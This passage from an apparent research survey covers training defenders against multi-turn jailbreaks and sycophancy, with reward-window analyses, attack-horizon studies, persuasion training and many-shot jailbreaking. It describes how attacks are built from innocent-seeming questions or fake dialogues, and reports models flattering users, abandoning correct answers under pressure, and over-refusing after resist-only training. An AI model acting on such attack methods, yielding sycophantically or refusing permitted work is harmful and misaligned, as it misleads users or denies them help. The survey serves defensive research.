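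The own-turn reward is a per-turn objective, while the summed reward is a whole-conversation objective. The final-turn reward is also a whole-conversation objective if the last reply determines the conversation's outcome.

Two four-turn conversations might be identical until the last turn. If the tutor gives in there, its scores are 1, 1, 1, 0. If it holds firm, they are 1, 1, 1, 1.

| Reward | Tutor gives way | Tutor holds firm | Difference at each turn |
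|---|---|---|---|
| Final turn | –, –, –, 0 | –, –, –, 1 | –, –, –, 1 |
| Own turn | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Summed | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Windowed, K = 1 | 2, 2, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

Training compares the two conversations turn by turn, so the last column shows which replies each reward penalizes for the failure. The summed reward penalizes all four replies equally, the window of one penalizes the last two, and the own-turn reward penalizes only the fourth.

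Blaming every reply for a later failure can show how an early reply affects later turns, which the own-turn reward misses. Suppose that in the second turn the tutor either supplies the first step or asks the pupil to try it. A judge looking only at that turn accepts both. But if the tutor later gives way in 60% of the conversations where it supplied the step and in 40% of the others, the summed reward from the second turn onwards averages 2.4 after supplying the step and 2.6 after asking the pupil to try. Over many conversations, training will favour asking. If the choice in the second turn doesn't affect the ending, both options receive the same undeserved blame on average, so training favours neither.

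The averaging takes a lot of data. Each sum in this example is either 2 or 3, so a difference of 0.2 between the averages is twice its standard error only after about 50 conversations of each kind. The own-turn reward has much less noise, but it never includes anything that happens after the reply.

### MTSA's case for looking ahead

*MTSA* argues against training only the last reply and treating everything before it as fixed. *MTSA* takes this argument and most of its mathematics from *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), which studies ordinary conversations.

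The problem is *covariate shift*, a mismatch between the situations a model trains on and those it later encounters. Suppose the tutor learns to handle sixth turns from transcripts in which an older tutor wrote the first five replies. In the fourth turn, the new tutor may ask for an explanation where the old one confirmed a line. It could then reach a sixth turn unlike any it trained on, so good results on the old transcripts don't show that it will respond well.

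Gao and colleagues therefore generate new conversations with the current model in each round of training. In tests with a simulated user, their method's advantage over DPO was greatest in later turns, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained with it outperformed a 70-billion-parameter model on long dialogues. The tests measured the general quality of replies, so they provide no direct evidence about safety.

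*MTSA* adds that harm builds up over a conversation and predicts that last-turn training will generalise poorly, but it compares the two approaches only on token use. Its own method trains on 34% fewer tokens, but generating new endings for conversations brings its total to about 20% more than last-turn training. (The paper reports 17% because it divides by the larger total.) In a separate comparison, its defender won more often on safety and helpfulness than models trained with SFT, DPO or a related preference method, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of looking ahead.

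### Deriving the loss

Let s be the conversation up to the user's latest message and y a possible reply. Q(s, y) is the reward the model can expect at the end of the conversation if it gives reply y and then carries on as it currently does. Training should raise Q without moving the model too far from its present behaviour, so it maximises

average of Q(s, y) − (1/η) · KL(π_new ‖ π_old)

where η says how large a change is worth making for a given gain in reward. The best solution has the same form as the ideal RLHF update in the discussion of sycophancy:

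π_new(y|s) = π_old(y|s) · e^(η·Q(s, y)) / Z(s)

Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would require a sum over every possible reply, but it is the same for all replies to s. Taking logarithms of this equation for two replies, y and y′, and subtracting one from the other removes it:

(1/η) · [log(π_new(y|s) / π_old(y|s)) − log(π_new(y′|s) / π_old(y′|s))] = Q(s, y) − Q(s, y′)

Nobody knows Q exactly, but the developer can continue the conversation once from each reply and score the two endings, R and R′. On average, R − R′ equals the difference in Q. Writing M for the left-hand side of the equation, the training loss is the squared error:

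loss = [M − (R − R′)]²

The formula printed in *MTSA* has the square in a different place:

M − (R − R′)²

That version cannot work because the model being trained affects only M, so the loss would fall without limit as y became less likely, whatever the rewards were. Suppose η is 1, the reply that offers to check the pupil's next line leads to an ending with a reward of 0.9, and the reply that only confirms the line leads to one with a reward of 0.4. With M starting at 0, the correct loss is 0.25 and reaches zero when the odds of the better reply over the worse have risen by a factor of e^0.5, about 1.65. The printed loss starts at −0.25 and drops to −1.25 if those odds fall by a factor of e. Gao and colleagues square the whole difference, and *MTSA*'s description of the loss's purpose fits their version, so the misplaced square is probably a printing error.

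The size of the rewards matters too. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this method, they initially normalised the reward gaps, so the target for the difference between the two log-ratios was about 1. Training reached that target but didn't change the model's behaviour. On a 300-token reply, a change of 1 is only about 0.003 per token. With the rewards at their original scale, the target was near 350 and the method worked.

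Another problem is that *MTSA* samples several continuations and keeps those with the highest and lowest rewards, so part of the gap between them is luck. Suppose four replies are equally good and each leads to a safe ending half the time. The best and worst endings will differ in 14 cases out of 16, and the model will learn a baseless preference from them. Gao and colleagues avoid this by drawing two replies at random.

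They also prove that their method can match any policy whose conversations the training data covers, with an error that shrinks as the number of rounds T grows. Part of that error falls only as 1/√T, so halving that part takes four times as many rounds, and *MTSA* ran three.

At least in its first round, *MTSA* looks for alternative replies only at turns where the defender replied harmfully. If the tutor's first bad reply is the worked solution in the fifth turn, the method can learn which reply at that point leads to a better ending. The confirmation in the fourth turn looks harmless, so the method would neither look for an alternative to it nor penalize it. The future reward covers only the turns from the first visible mistake onward, so it doesn't identify the earlier replies that led to that mistake.

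### Spreading one outcome over every turn

Ma and colleagues train only the last reply, but MTSA's objection applies only partly to their method. During training, the current defender writes all the earlier replies too, and only the user's messages are fixed. The developer can therefore reward just the last turn without using stale transcripts.

Ma and colleagues tested the alternative on Llama-3.1-8B by distributing the outcome reward over all the turns. The defender became less safe, and it refused harmless requests less often than in any other setting in the ablation. They conclude that spreading the reward weakens the decision to refuse and pushes the defender towards complying with everything. For the tutor, the reward for refusing in the sixth turn would also be credited to the five "comply" labels before it.

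Dilution could explain the result equally well. If five replies share one reward, the reply at the decisive turn gets a fifth of it. A defender that had learned less would also be less safe, and it would refuse less, because full training raises refusals of the harmless XSTest prompts from 8–9% to 20–22% under the same instructions. To tell a misleading signal from a weak one, the researchers would have to train the diluted version for longer, or compare defenders that refuse harmless requests equally often.

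The ablation is also weak evidence about own-turn rewards, because nobody judged the earlier replies on their merits. Miah and colleagues do judge them, in training a defender that reasons about the course of the conversation. They split each conversation into one training example per turn, each ending with a user message, and have Claude Sonnet 4.5 label every example with the assessment, risk score and action that the defender should produce. The correct action for an early turn of an attack can therefore be to help, and the developers do not have to infer it from how the attack ended.

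The reward for the risk score is 1 if the defender's score matches the label, −0.2 if it is one point too high, −0.4 if it is one point too low and −1 if it is off by more than one point, so missing a danger is penalized more than slightly overestimating one. The trained defender let through far fewer attacks than the original model and still complied with 93.3% of requests in tests of over-refusal. Its data and format differ too much from those of Ma and colleagues for these results to show how much the own-turn reward contributed. They do show that rewarding early turns does not necessarily make a defender weak.

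### How far ahead must a blocker look?

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of reward windows in *One Turn Too Late*. They built TurnGate, a separate model based on Qwen3-4B that reads each reply before the user does and either passes it on or replaces it with a refusal, which ends the conversation.

Shen and colleagues reward the blocker for stopping a harmful conversation at the first turn where delivering the reply would give a capable person enough information to do the harm. They also reward it for leaving harmless conversations alone, and penalise it for blocking too early, too late or without cause. The right turn to block depends on the replies as well as the requests. If the tutor answers the pupil's fifth message with a general hint, the pupil does not yet have everything they need, but if the tutor works through a nearly identical problem, they may already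 have it.

The training and test data consisted of 8,000 harmful conversations about chemistry and computer security, and 8,000 harmless ones that used similar technical vocabulary. An attacker model built each harmful conversation by searching for a sequence of innocent-looking questions. A separate check after every reply recorded when the accumulated information became enough to cause harm, so each harmful conversation was labeled with the exact turn to block.

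TurnGate originally used the summed reward. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) retrained it with windows of 0 to 6 later turns and with the full sum, keeping everything else the same. The blocker scores each reply and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. At the original threshold of 0.5, longer windows generally did better.

That advantage nearly disappeared once Wei and colleagues chose the best threshold for each version on separate validation data. These thresholds were 0.34 for the own-turn reward and 0.46 for the full sum, so the own-turn version had been blocking too rarely at 0.5.

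| | Own-turn reward | Full sum |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations left alone | 76.5% | 78.0% |
| Harmful conversations blocked at the right turn | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Blocked too early | 38.0% | 37.6% |
| Blocked too late or never | 21.9% | 22.3% |
| Combined score | 0.661 | 0.664 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the share of harmless conversations that were not blocked and a score for harmful conversations that gives partial credit for blocking too early. For example, blocking at the third turn when the fourth was correct earns 0.75. The combined score stayed between 0.659 and 0.664 across all eight windows.

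A measure that needs no threshold showed the same result. For every window, the blocker had between an 80.8% and 81.0% chance of scoring a randomly chosen turn that should be blocked higher than one that should not. Wei and colleagues trained each version only once, but with differences this small, more runs are unlikely to reveal a large benefit from looking ahead. Recognising the right turn matters much more, and even the best version did so in only two in five harmful conversations.

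### Which turns does an attack need?

Wei and colleagues also examined how much of an attack's history matters. They took the attacker's messages from a finished conversation, dropped the earliest ones, and sent the rest to the target in a new conversation, and the target wrote new replies. The *effective horizon* is the smallest number of final messages needed to reach the original level of harm.

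In one attack of five turns, the last message alone scored 4 out of 5 for harm, while the last two together scored 5, matching the full attack, so the effective horizon was 2. Among successful attacks of three or more turns, the effective horizon averaged 50–60% of the conversation's length. It averaged 51% across the 111 successful five-turn attacks from a larger run of X-Teaming. These averages may be too low, because each length tested gives the attack another chance to succeed by luck. Even when the horizon is short, the attacker may have needed the replies to the dropped messages to work out what to ask next.

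The same distinction appeared in training attackers. An existing method gives every message the same credit for the final outcome. Wei and colleagues cut the credit for messages before the effective horizon to between 10% and 30%, depending on the target model, and success within three attempts rose by an average of 6.9 points. Removing that credit entirely helped in five of nine tests and hurt in four. Early messages therefore seem to deserve some credit, but less than late ones. The exact amounts are doubtful. On one test against Llama-3.1-8B, success was 83.8% with no early credit, 95.3% with 10%, 77.5% with 30% and 85.8% with full credit. This erratic pattern looks partly like chance variation between training runs.

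He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, removed earlier turns one at a time, each consisting of a message and its reply. They kept the attacker's last message and had the target write its last reply again. In successful attacks, removing a turn made the last reply safe in 47.1% of cases. They call such turns critical and the other 52.9% redundant. In failed attacks, removing a turn let the attack succeed 5.9% of the time, so a few turns had been protecting the target. Their method, a third one named TRACE, trains attackers.

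The 47.1% is a rough estimate. A target that gives a harmful last reply 80% of the time would give a safe one 20% of the time even when no turn is removed, so the test would count some turns as critical by chance. The test can also miss turns that matter. If the tutor confirmed a line in both the third and fourth turns, either confirmation might be enough for the pupil's argument in the sixth, so removing them one at a time would make both look redundant.

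He and colleagues then used the test to build training data for a defender. From 4,464 successful attacks, they collected 2,248 critical turns whose replies were harmless in themselves and 4,777 turns with harmful replies. A model replaced each harmful reply with a refusal or a safe alternative. It replaced each harmless reply with one that still helped but revealed less and stated what the help was for. In the fourth turn, for example, the tutor might confirm the pupil's line and add that it can check only work the pupil has already done. They then used DPO to train the defender to prefer the new replies.

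Three multi-turn attacks succeeded against the original Qwen2.5-7B 62.2% of the time on average. (The paper prints 58.6%, which does not match its three separate figures.) Training on the harmful turns alone cut this to 9.6%, and adding the risky earlier turns cut it to 9.0%. With 159 requests per attack, the second drop is from 46 successful attacks to 43, which could easily be chance. The score on graduate-level science questions also rose from 32.0% to 35.6% when the earlier turns were included, but that test does not measure whether the defender refuses harmless requests. In this experiment, nearly all of the protection came from training on the turns where the harm was already visible.

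### Why the answers differ

These experiments disagree less than they seem to, because the models they train influence the conversation to different degrees. TurnGate can only let a reply through or end the conversation. Letting the second reply through does not change what the user or the assistant writes in the fifth turn. Later rewards therefore provide little information about earlier decisions, and a window of zero should do about as well as the full sum. The TurnGate result does not apply to a tutor, because the pupil builds on the replies the tutor writes.

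Ma and colleagues' defender has more influence, since its earlier replies stay in the context when it writes the last one. But the user's next message is the same whatever the defender says. If the tutor redirected the pupil in the third turn, the scripted pupil would carry on regardless, and the reward could not show that the redirection had worked. *MTSA* uses an attacker that reads each reply, so an early choice can change everything that follows. Future rewards can help most in this setting, but they are also noisiest there.

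Early turns also matter more to an attacker, which has to use them to set up the decisive turn and so gains from learning which ones worked. In He and colleagues' experiments, crediting individual turns raised their attacker's average success from 72.4% to 81.6%. A defender can let all the early turns pass and still refuse at the decisive one. Whether an early turn is critical also depends on the target. Once training has made the target reliably refuse at the decisive turn, the attack fails with or without the early one. That would explain why nearly half of the earlier turns were critical to the attacks, while training on them added so little to the defence.

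This reasoning works best when the harm lies in a single reply. In the conversations that Shen and colleagues collected, the harm builds up over many useful answers, and a late refusal cannot take back what the user already has. A refusal also comes too late when a pupil has got the tutor to confirm every line but the last. In such cases the developer needs labels for the earlier replies, and an own-turn reward can supply them only if the judge considers what the pupil has already received.

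A proper test would train the same defender against an adaptive attacker separately with final-turn, own-turn and summed rewards, then compare the results at equal rates of over-refusal. None of these papers does this. The rates must be equal because a reward can look better merely by making the defender stricter, as the longer windows did at TurnGate's original threshold. Ma and colleagues' format would make the rates easy to match, since the probability the defender gives to the label "refuse" can serve as a score with an adjustable threshold. For a rule that a single reply can break, the final-turn reward is a sensible place to start, provided the defender writes its own earlier replies during training. This reward needs the fewest judgements, and no experiment has shown that a defender loses much safety by using it.

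## Can a model hold its views and still accept good reasons?

The maths tutor should never give away the final answer, but it should sometimes change its mind about a line of working. It should admit a sign error that the pupil has found, but stand by the line if the pupil merely insists that it is wrong. Training that always rewards firmness teaches the tutor to defend its errors, while ordinary preference training, which tends to favour agreement, teaches it to give in when the pupil insists.

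### Training for both cases

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduces Persuasion-Balanced Training, which trains models on both at once. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, discuss a trivia question in at most four messages. Each first answers alone, because otherwise the second model tends to copy the first. Then one argues for its answer with logic, emotion or a claim to credibility, while the other is told to be receptive or resistant. Each instruction produces a separate reply, so the discussion branches, and a branch ends when the models agree.

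Each reply y receives a score:

s(y) = c(y) + Σ s(y′)

Here c(y) is 1 if the reply y gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers every message y′ that directly follows y. Suppose the tutor correctly says that x is 7 and the pupil argues for 5. A reply that keeps the answer 7 and leads to two more messages with the same answer scores 3, while a reply that switches to 5 ends the branch and scores 0. Training therefore favours the reply that keeps the correct answer.

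The formula works less well when the tutor is wrong. Accepting the correction earns 1 and ends the branch, while refusing it earns 0, but later messages that fix the mistake could still earn 2. As printed, the formula can therefore reward stubbornness, except in the last message, because no messages follow it.

The researchers pair competing replies to the same message, keep the pairs whose answers differ, and discard surplus examples of resistance so that examples of resistance and acceptance balance. They then fine-tune on the better replies and apply DPO. They also train some models only to resist and others only to accept. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-70B ended up with the right answer on new trivia questions when the other side argued against a right answer and when it argued for one.

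| Training | Started right, heard a bad argument | Started wrong, heard a good argument | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only to resist persuasion left the model almost unable to accept corrections. It also did not make this model better at resisting, partly because some training runs taught it to refuse to answer questions at all. It did improve resistance on the two smaller models. On Llama-3.1-8B, resistance rose from 27.1% to 54.7%, but acceptance of good arguments fell from 59.2% to 19.4%.

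When an adversary argued for false claims over several rounds, the untrained 70B model adopted them 60.8% of the time, the balanced model 22.7% and the resist-only model 15.1%. This test doesn't measure whether a model accepts good reasons, so a developer who ran only this test would have chosen the resist-only model.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how the balanced 8B model decides when to change its answer. They could predict its choice 96% of the time using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident either side sounded made no significant difference. The model had apparently learned to adopt whichever answer it found more plausible. This works for trivia, where a model can often recognise a right answer that it failed to produce, but it is not the same as judging an argument and would not help a model that is confidently wrong.

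### What followed

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, extended the idea to three turns of persuasion and added questions about safety. They used multiple-choice questions and seven kinds of message, including evidence, expert opinion, emotional appeals and plain repetition. If the model's first answer was right, the user argued for a wrong one, and if it was wrong, the user argued for the right one. The researchers built preference pairs from these conversations, with GPT-4o-mini writing the better replies. The results for Llama-3.1-8B after three turns were:

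| Training | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Knowledge: corrections accepted | Safety: right answers abandoned | Safety: corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Resist only | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Both | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

After balanced training, the model accepted valid corrections on safety questions almost as often as before and gave in to wrong ones far less often. On knowledge questions, it still abandoned nearly three-quarters of its right answers. Whether right or wrong, the user claims in each message that "the correct answer is actually" some option and adds the same kinds of appeal, so the model has to rely on its existing knowledge. This may explain the difference, because the model can often recognise the safe option in a safety question but initially answered only 37% of the knowledge questions correctly.

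The figures for accepted safety corrections also rest on few questions. Both kinds of training raised the model's initial accuracy on safety questions to about 90%, which left roughly 50 wrong answers in the test set to correct. The drop to 1.2% is still far too large to be due to chance.

For the open models in the study, arguments worked no better than repeating the wrong answer. Repetition alone made the models abandon 76.0% of their right answers, slightly more than any of the six kinds of argument did. Emotional appeals were the least effective, at about 66%. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama et al., 2026) found something similar in newer models that reason about images. When the pressure was part of the original question, a bare statement of the wrong answer changed 57.9% of right answers on average, more than claims of authority or social consensus did. Answering before the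 pressure came protected some models but not others. When the pressure came in a second message, after the model had answered, Grok 4.2 gave way much less often (10.8%, compared with 36.9%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often (51.2%, compared with 40.1%).

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) separated pressure from evidence more cleanly in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. When the model answers correctly in their tests, the user names a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. When the model answers incorrectly, the user supplies a reference note that supports the right answer. The team trained four open models with DPO to resist the pressure, use the evidence, or do both.

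The side effects of training a model to resist pressure varied widely between datasets. On a fact-checking set, Llama-3.1-8B gave way 32.9 points less often after this training, but it also used a reference note to correct itself 53.7 points less often. On questions about obscure people and things, the same kind of training improved both abilities. Training for both at once helped, but one or both abilities still failed to improve in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

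A possible reason is that models use many of the same internal mechanisms to change an answer, whatever prompted the change. Between 38% and 90% of the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behaviour were the same, depending on the model and dataset. Ma, Zou and colleagues tried to separate the two behaviours by adjusting the models' activations, with modest success that varied by model.

But their evidence is always genuine. A model that believed every reference note and ignored every bare assertion would get a perfect score, even though a persuader could fool it with a false note. Models already give some weight to the source, since all four corrected themselves less often when the researchers presented the same note as the user's own claim.

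*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that training on preference pairs with DPO can pass on sycophancy from the model that wrote the preferred replies. The data contained no overt sycophantic agreement, and only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the preferred replies for Tan and colleagues, abandoned 71.3% of its right answers on the knowledge questions. Their resist-only model showed no sign of having picked this up, but a developer should probably test the model that writes the preferred replies for sycophancy before using them.

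### Splitting the reward

A single score for each reply cannot distinguish a model that gives in to pressure from one that ignores evidence. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the reward into parts. It uses 800 questions in maths, physics, political science and matters of opinion, each with two passages written to support opposite answers. A user claiming one of three levels of authority then asserts the first of these answers, whichever passage is in the prompt. The model should follow the passage and ignore the authority.

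The researchers also record the model's reply to the same question and passage without any pressure. They call this the baseline, b. A small language model trained to compare sentences estimates how likely it is that one text implies or contradicts another, and these estimates supply most of the reward for a new reply y:

- *Pressure resistance*, R_p = 1 − P(b contradicts y), rewards staying close to the unpressured reply.
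- *Context fidelity*, R_c = P(b implies y), rewards following the passage.
- *Position consistency*, R_pos = P(b implies y) − P(b contradicts y), counts only when the passage opposes the user. It stops the model from escaping into vague replies.
- *Generic agreement*, R_g, is P(o implies y), plus 1 if the reply contains hedging phrases. It is a penalty.
- *Factual correctness*, R_q, uses the same formula as context fidelity but applies only to maths and physics, where the researchers treat b as the true answer.

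For factual questions, the total is

R = α·R_q + β·R_c + γ·R_p + ε·R_pos − δ·R_g

and for the others, α is added to the weight on R_p instead. Suppose a textbook passage shows that x is 7, while a user claiming to be a professor says it is 5. A reply that keeps to 7 might have an 80% chance of being implied by the baseline, a 5% chance of contradicting it and no agreement with the user. Leaving out R_q and setting the other weights to 1, it earns 0.80 + 0.95 + 0.75 = 2.50. A reply that switches to 5, with chances of 2% and 90% and an agreement score of 0.80, earns 0.02 + 0.10 − 0.88 − 0.80 = −1.56.

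The agreement penalty applies even when the passage supports the user. In that case, the first two terms reward agreement and the penalty discourages it, so the net effect depends on their weights. This is awkward for a method meant to preserve justified agreement.

Training has two phases. The first is supervised fine-tuning on unpressured replies to both passages, which gives the model practice at answering from evidence. The second is GRPO with the divided reward and four attempts per prompt. Both phases are necessary. After the first phase alone, Llama-3.1-8B held its position on opinion questions under the strongest pressure 74.1% of the time, down from 88.7% before training. The second phase raised this to 95.2%. Removing only the first phase made the model worse on all four of the study's main measures.

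Across seven models, the share of replies in which the model kept its position under pressure rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinion questions. These gains are small because the models already rarely gave way in this test. A separate sycophancy test is more informative. In it, the user suggests a wrong answer within the question, a form of pressure absent from the training data. All five models tested adopted the wrong answer about 16 percentage points less often. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 71.5% to 55.0%, still more than half. The method did not reduce moral sycophancy or the tendency to accept a user's framing of a problem.

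Mohsin and colleagues did not test it over many turns. They put the passage, the claimed authority and the question in one prompt, and used a follow-up in only one test, where the user asks "Are you sure?". Llama-3.1-8B never gave in to that question, even before training. But Ma, Zou and colleagues found that the same model abandoned 70.5% of its right answers when the user also named a wrong answer, so passing the "Are you sure?" test is weak evidence that a model resists persuasion.

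Some of the numbers also need checking. The trained Llama-3.1 has the same four scores on factual and opinion questions, and the paper gives a negative value for a measure it defines as an average of probabilities. The ablations are more persuasive than any single score, because removing a term mostly harmed the behaviour that term was meant to control. For example, removing the pressure term made the model about five times as sensitive to pressure, but it still followed the passages nearly as well.

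### How far values move

When a model and a user disagree about a fact, a developer can look up who was right. Moral questions may have no agreed answer, so most researchers only measure whether the model changed its view on them.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one model tried over ten rounds to change another's stated position on moral dilemmas and on borderline requests that some models accept and others refuse. GPT-5 changed its position in 54.7% of cases after a two-sided debate, 60.8% after appeals to values, 65.7% after appeals to empathy and 72.7% when the persuader relied on information. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the approach. Both models are now more than a year old.

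When GPT-5 instead rated its agreement from 0 to 100, informational persuasion moved its rating by an average of 29.4 points, so its changes of position were not just small shifts on questions where it was nearly undecided. The models' stated positions shifted mostly in the early rounds, but their choices in tasks that required acting on a position kept changing as the conversation grew. A test that measures only stated opinions after a few turns could therefore miss part of the effect.

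Other experiments found much smaller changes. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a GPT model debating everyday dilemmas with Gemini changed its verdict in 0.6% of them, while Gemini changed its own in 41.2%. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) simulated conversations between characters with assigned values. By its stricter measure, only 1.9% of the characters played by GPT-4o drifted from their initial values, as did 6.4% of those played by the small model Gemma-4-E4B. No character in that simulation was assigned to persuade the others. The rates depend so much on the model and the format that a single figure for "value drift" is not very informative.

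*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) put sustained pressure on five claims chosen as candidates for beliefs that a model would never give up. Some models released a few months after the first ones tested refused to abandon some of these claims. The paper contrasts the models with people, who often dismiss an argument against something fundamental without engaging with it. The models treated even fundamental claims as positions to defend with reasons, so a skilled opponent can attack those reasons. Openness to argument is good in a discussion partner, but it becomes a weakness when the other side can keep producing arguments indefinitely.

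Liscio and colleagues' October 2026 study, which tracked values over ten turns, also steered the assistant with instructions or by changing its activations. In some conversations, the assistant and the simulated user pushed towards opposite values. The value the model already favoured had the higher average score in 39 of 48 such comparisons, regardless of which side was pushing for it. That value would usually score higher without steering too, so the result shows that pressure seldom overturned a preference but doesn't rule out smaller effects.

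Instructions often worked at first but then lost much of their effect. When Qwen3-14B was told to favour self-direction and the user pushed for security, its score for self-direction relative to security fell from 2.10 in the first reply to between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second onwards. Changing the model's activations usually had a more lasting effect, but changes in some directions made the model repeat itself endlessly. Liscio and colleagues did not train models to hold their values more stably. Their classifier is only moderately accurate and was trained on isolated texts rather than conversations.

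### People who want advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) provides the most direct evidence from real users. In a sample of a million conversations, an automated classifier found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, for instance by agreeing that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

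Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Pushback may not cause the whole difference, since people may push back most on problems where neutral advice is hardest to give.

Anthropic trained Claude on this kind of pressure using synthetic scenarios about relationships. It built them around common patterns it had identified, such as users criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying large amounts of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of principles for Claude. The published account omits the number of turns in the scenarios.

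To test the result, Anthropic took real conversations that users had shared as feedback, in which earlier models had been sycophantic, and had the new models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. This test is demanding because the model has to change course after apparently agreeing several times. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it improved in other areas too. But much else changed between the two versions, and Anthropic says it cannot attribute the improvement to the new training data.

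A good system prompt can achieve a similar reduction without training. *FIGS* (2026) measured sycophancy over several turns on recent models and tested a system prompt that told them to hold a position under pressure while responding warmly to what the user discloses. Sycophancy fell from 27.4% to 8.2% on GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 24.9% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. A colder, strictly factual prompt cut Gemini's rate by another 17.5 points, but raised its rate of failing to give warranted emotional support by 40.9 points. The colder prompt reduced empathy much as resist-only training reduces openness to correction.

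### Very little training on rapport or moral argument

Among these studies, only Anthropic's trains a model on anything close to the personal pressure of a long conversation. The two projects that balance resistance and acceptance include emotional appeals, but their conversations are short (at most four messages in the first and three rounds of persuasion in the second) and concern questions with fixed answers. Ma, Zou and colleagues use two turns, and Mohsin and colleagues put everything into one prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) also uses single prompts in its work on sycophancy, where it trains a model to give the same answer whether or not the user has mentioned preferring a wrong one. The studies of shifting values, including those with ten rounds, measure the shift but don't train a model to resist it.

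*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) comes closest to training on moral pressure. It rewarded a 27-billion-parameter model for its moral reasoning while sometimes telling it to adopt a ruthless character. The trained model resisted characters it had not seen in training far better than it had before training. A control model trained with the same characters but random rewards gained no comparable resistance, so exposure to pressure was not enough without a meaningful reward. However, adopting a character is very different from yielding to a friend's arguments one at a time.

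The main obstacle is deciding what to reward. Anthropic uses written principles, and *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the judgements of simulated people with a stake in the matter. Either method could grade a ten-turn moral argument. To teach a model the difference between firmness and stubbornness, a developer would also need pairs of conversations that match in warmth, length and persistence, where only one contains a good reason to change position. None of these projects has built such a set.

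## Does resistance last deep into long conversations?

Most published training conversations are short. SafeMTData and XGuard-Train average about five turns, *MTSA* stops at five, and X-Teaming normally stops at seven. Real conversations can run to hundreds of turns. A pupil might keep one chat with the maths tutor open for a whole term, and a developer who trains the tutor on six-turn escalations learns little about how it will behave in the 200th turn.

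Even if the risk of giving way stays constant at one in a thousand per turn, a model has an 18% chance of giving way at least once in 200 turns. Most research on long contexts examines whether the risk at each turn rises as the conversation gets longer.

### Resistance falls as bad examples accumulate

The most precise measurements come from many-shot jailbreaking, which doesn't use a real conversation. The attacker writes a fictional dialogue in which an assistant answers many harmful questions, then puts the real request at the end. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found that five of these question-and-answer pairs, or "shots", had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 shots were enough for all five models they tested. Those models are long out of date, but later work still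 relies on the paper's mathematics.

Anil and colleagues measured resistance as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply, averaged over many requests. It followed a power law:

R(n) = C · n^(−a) + K

Here n is the number of bad examples in the context. C is the level of resistance after one example when K is zero, a sets how fast resistance falls, and K is the floor. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, where C sets its height and a sets its slope.

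Suppose that C is 8, a is 0.5 and K is 0. Resistance is 8 after one example, 4 after four and 1 after 64. At 1, the harmful reply has a typical probability of about 37%. Training could delay this point in two ways:

| Change | Resistance after n examples | Examples needed to bring it down to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 / n^0.5 | 64 |
| C doubles | 16 / n^0.5 | 256 |
| a halves | 8 / n^0.25 | 4,096 |

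Training would have to make C eight times as large to reach 4,096 by raising the starting level alone. Attackers can also lower C again. Anil and colleagues found that many-shot prompting needed fewer examples when combined with another attack technique. Full protection at every length would require a slope of zero or a high enough floor.

A slope of zero would help against the attack but would probably also make the model less useful. The same kind of power law described how models learn from examples of harmless tasks, such as trivia and logical reasoning, so the attack probably uses the model's general ability to pick up patterns from its context. The maths tutor needs that ability to follow a pupil's notation. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from the examples, which made them more vulnerable on many tasks.

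### The dispute over the slope

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised C but did not lower a. They then fine-tuned the model on the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten bad examples followed by a safe reply, and tested it on prompts with up to 30. The model became safer when it had seen few bad examples, but each further example eroded its resistance about as fast as before, and the floor K did not change significantly. Reinforcement learning with prompts of the same length as in the fine-tuning gave similar results.

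Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation. They treat the model as weighing up which of several patterns the text follows, for example one in which the assistant refuses and one in which it complies. With two patterns, and in a simplified form, their account gives

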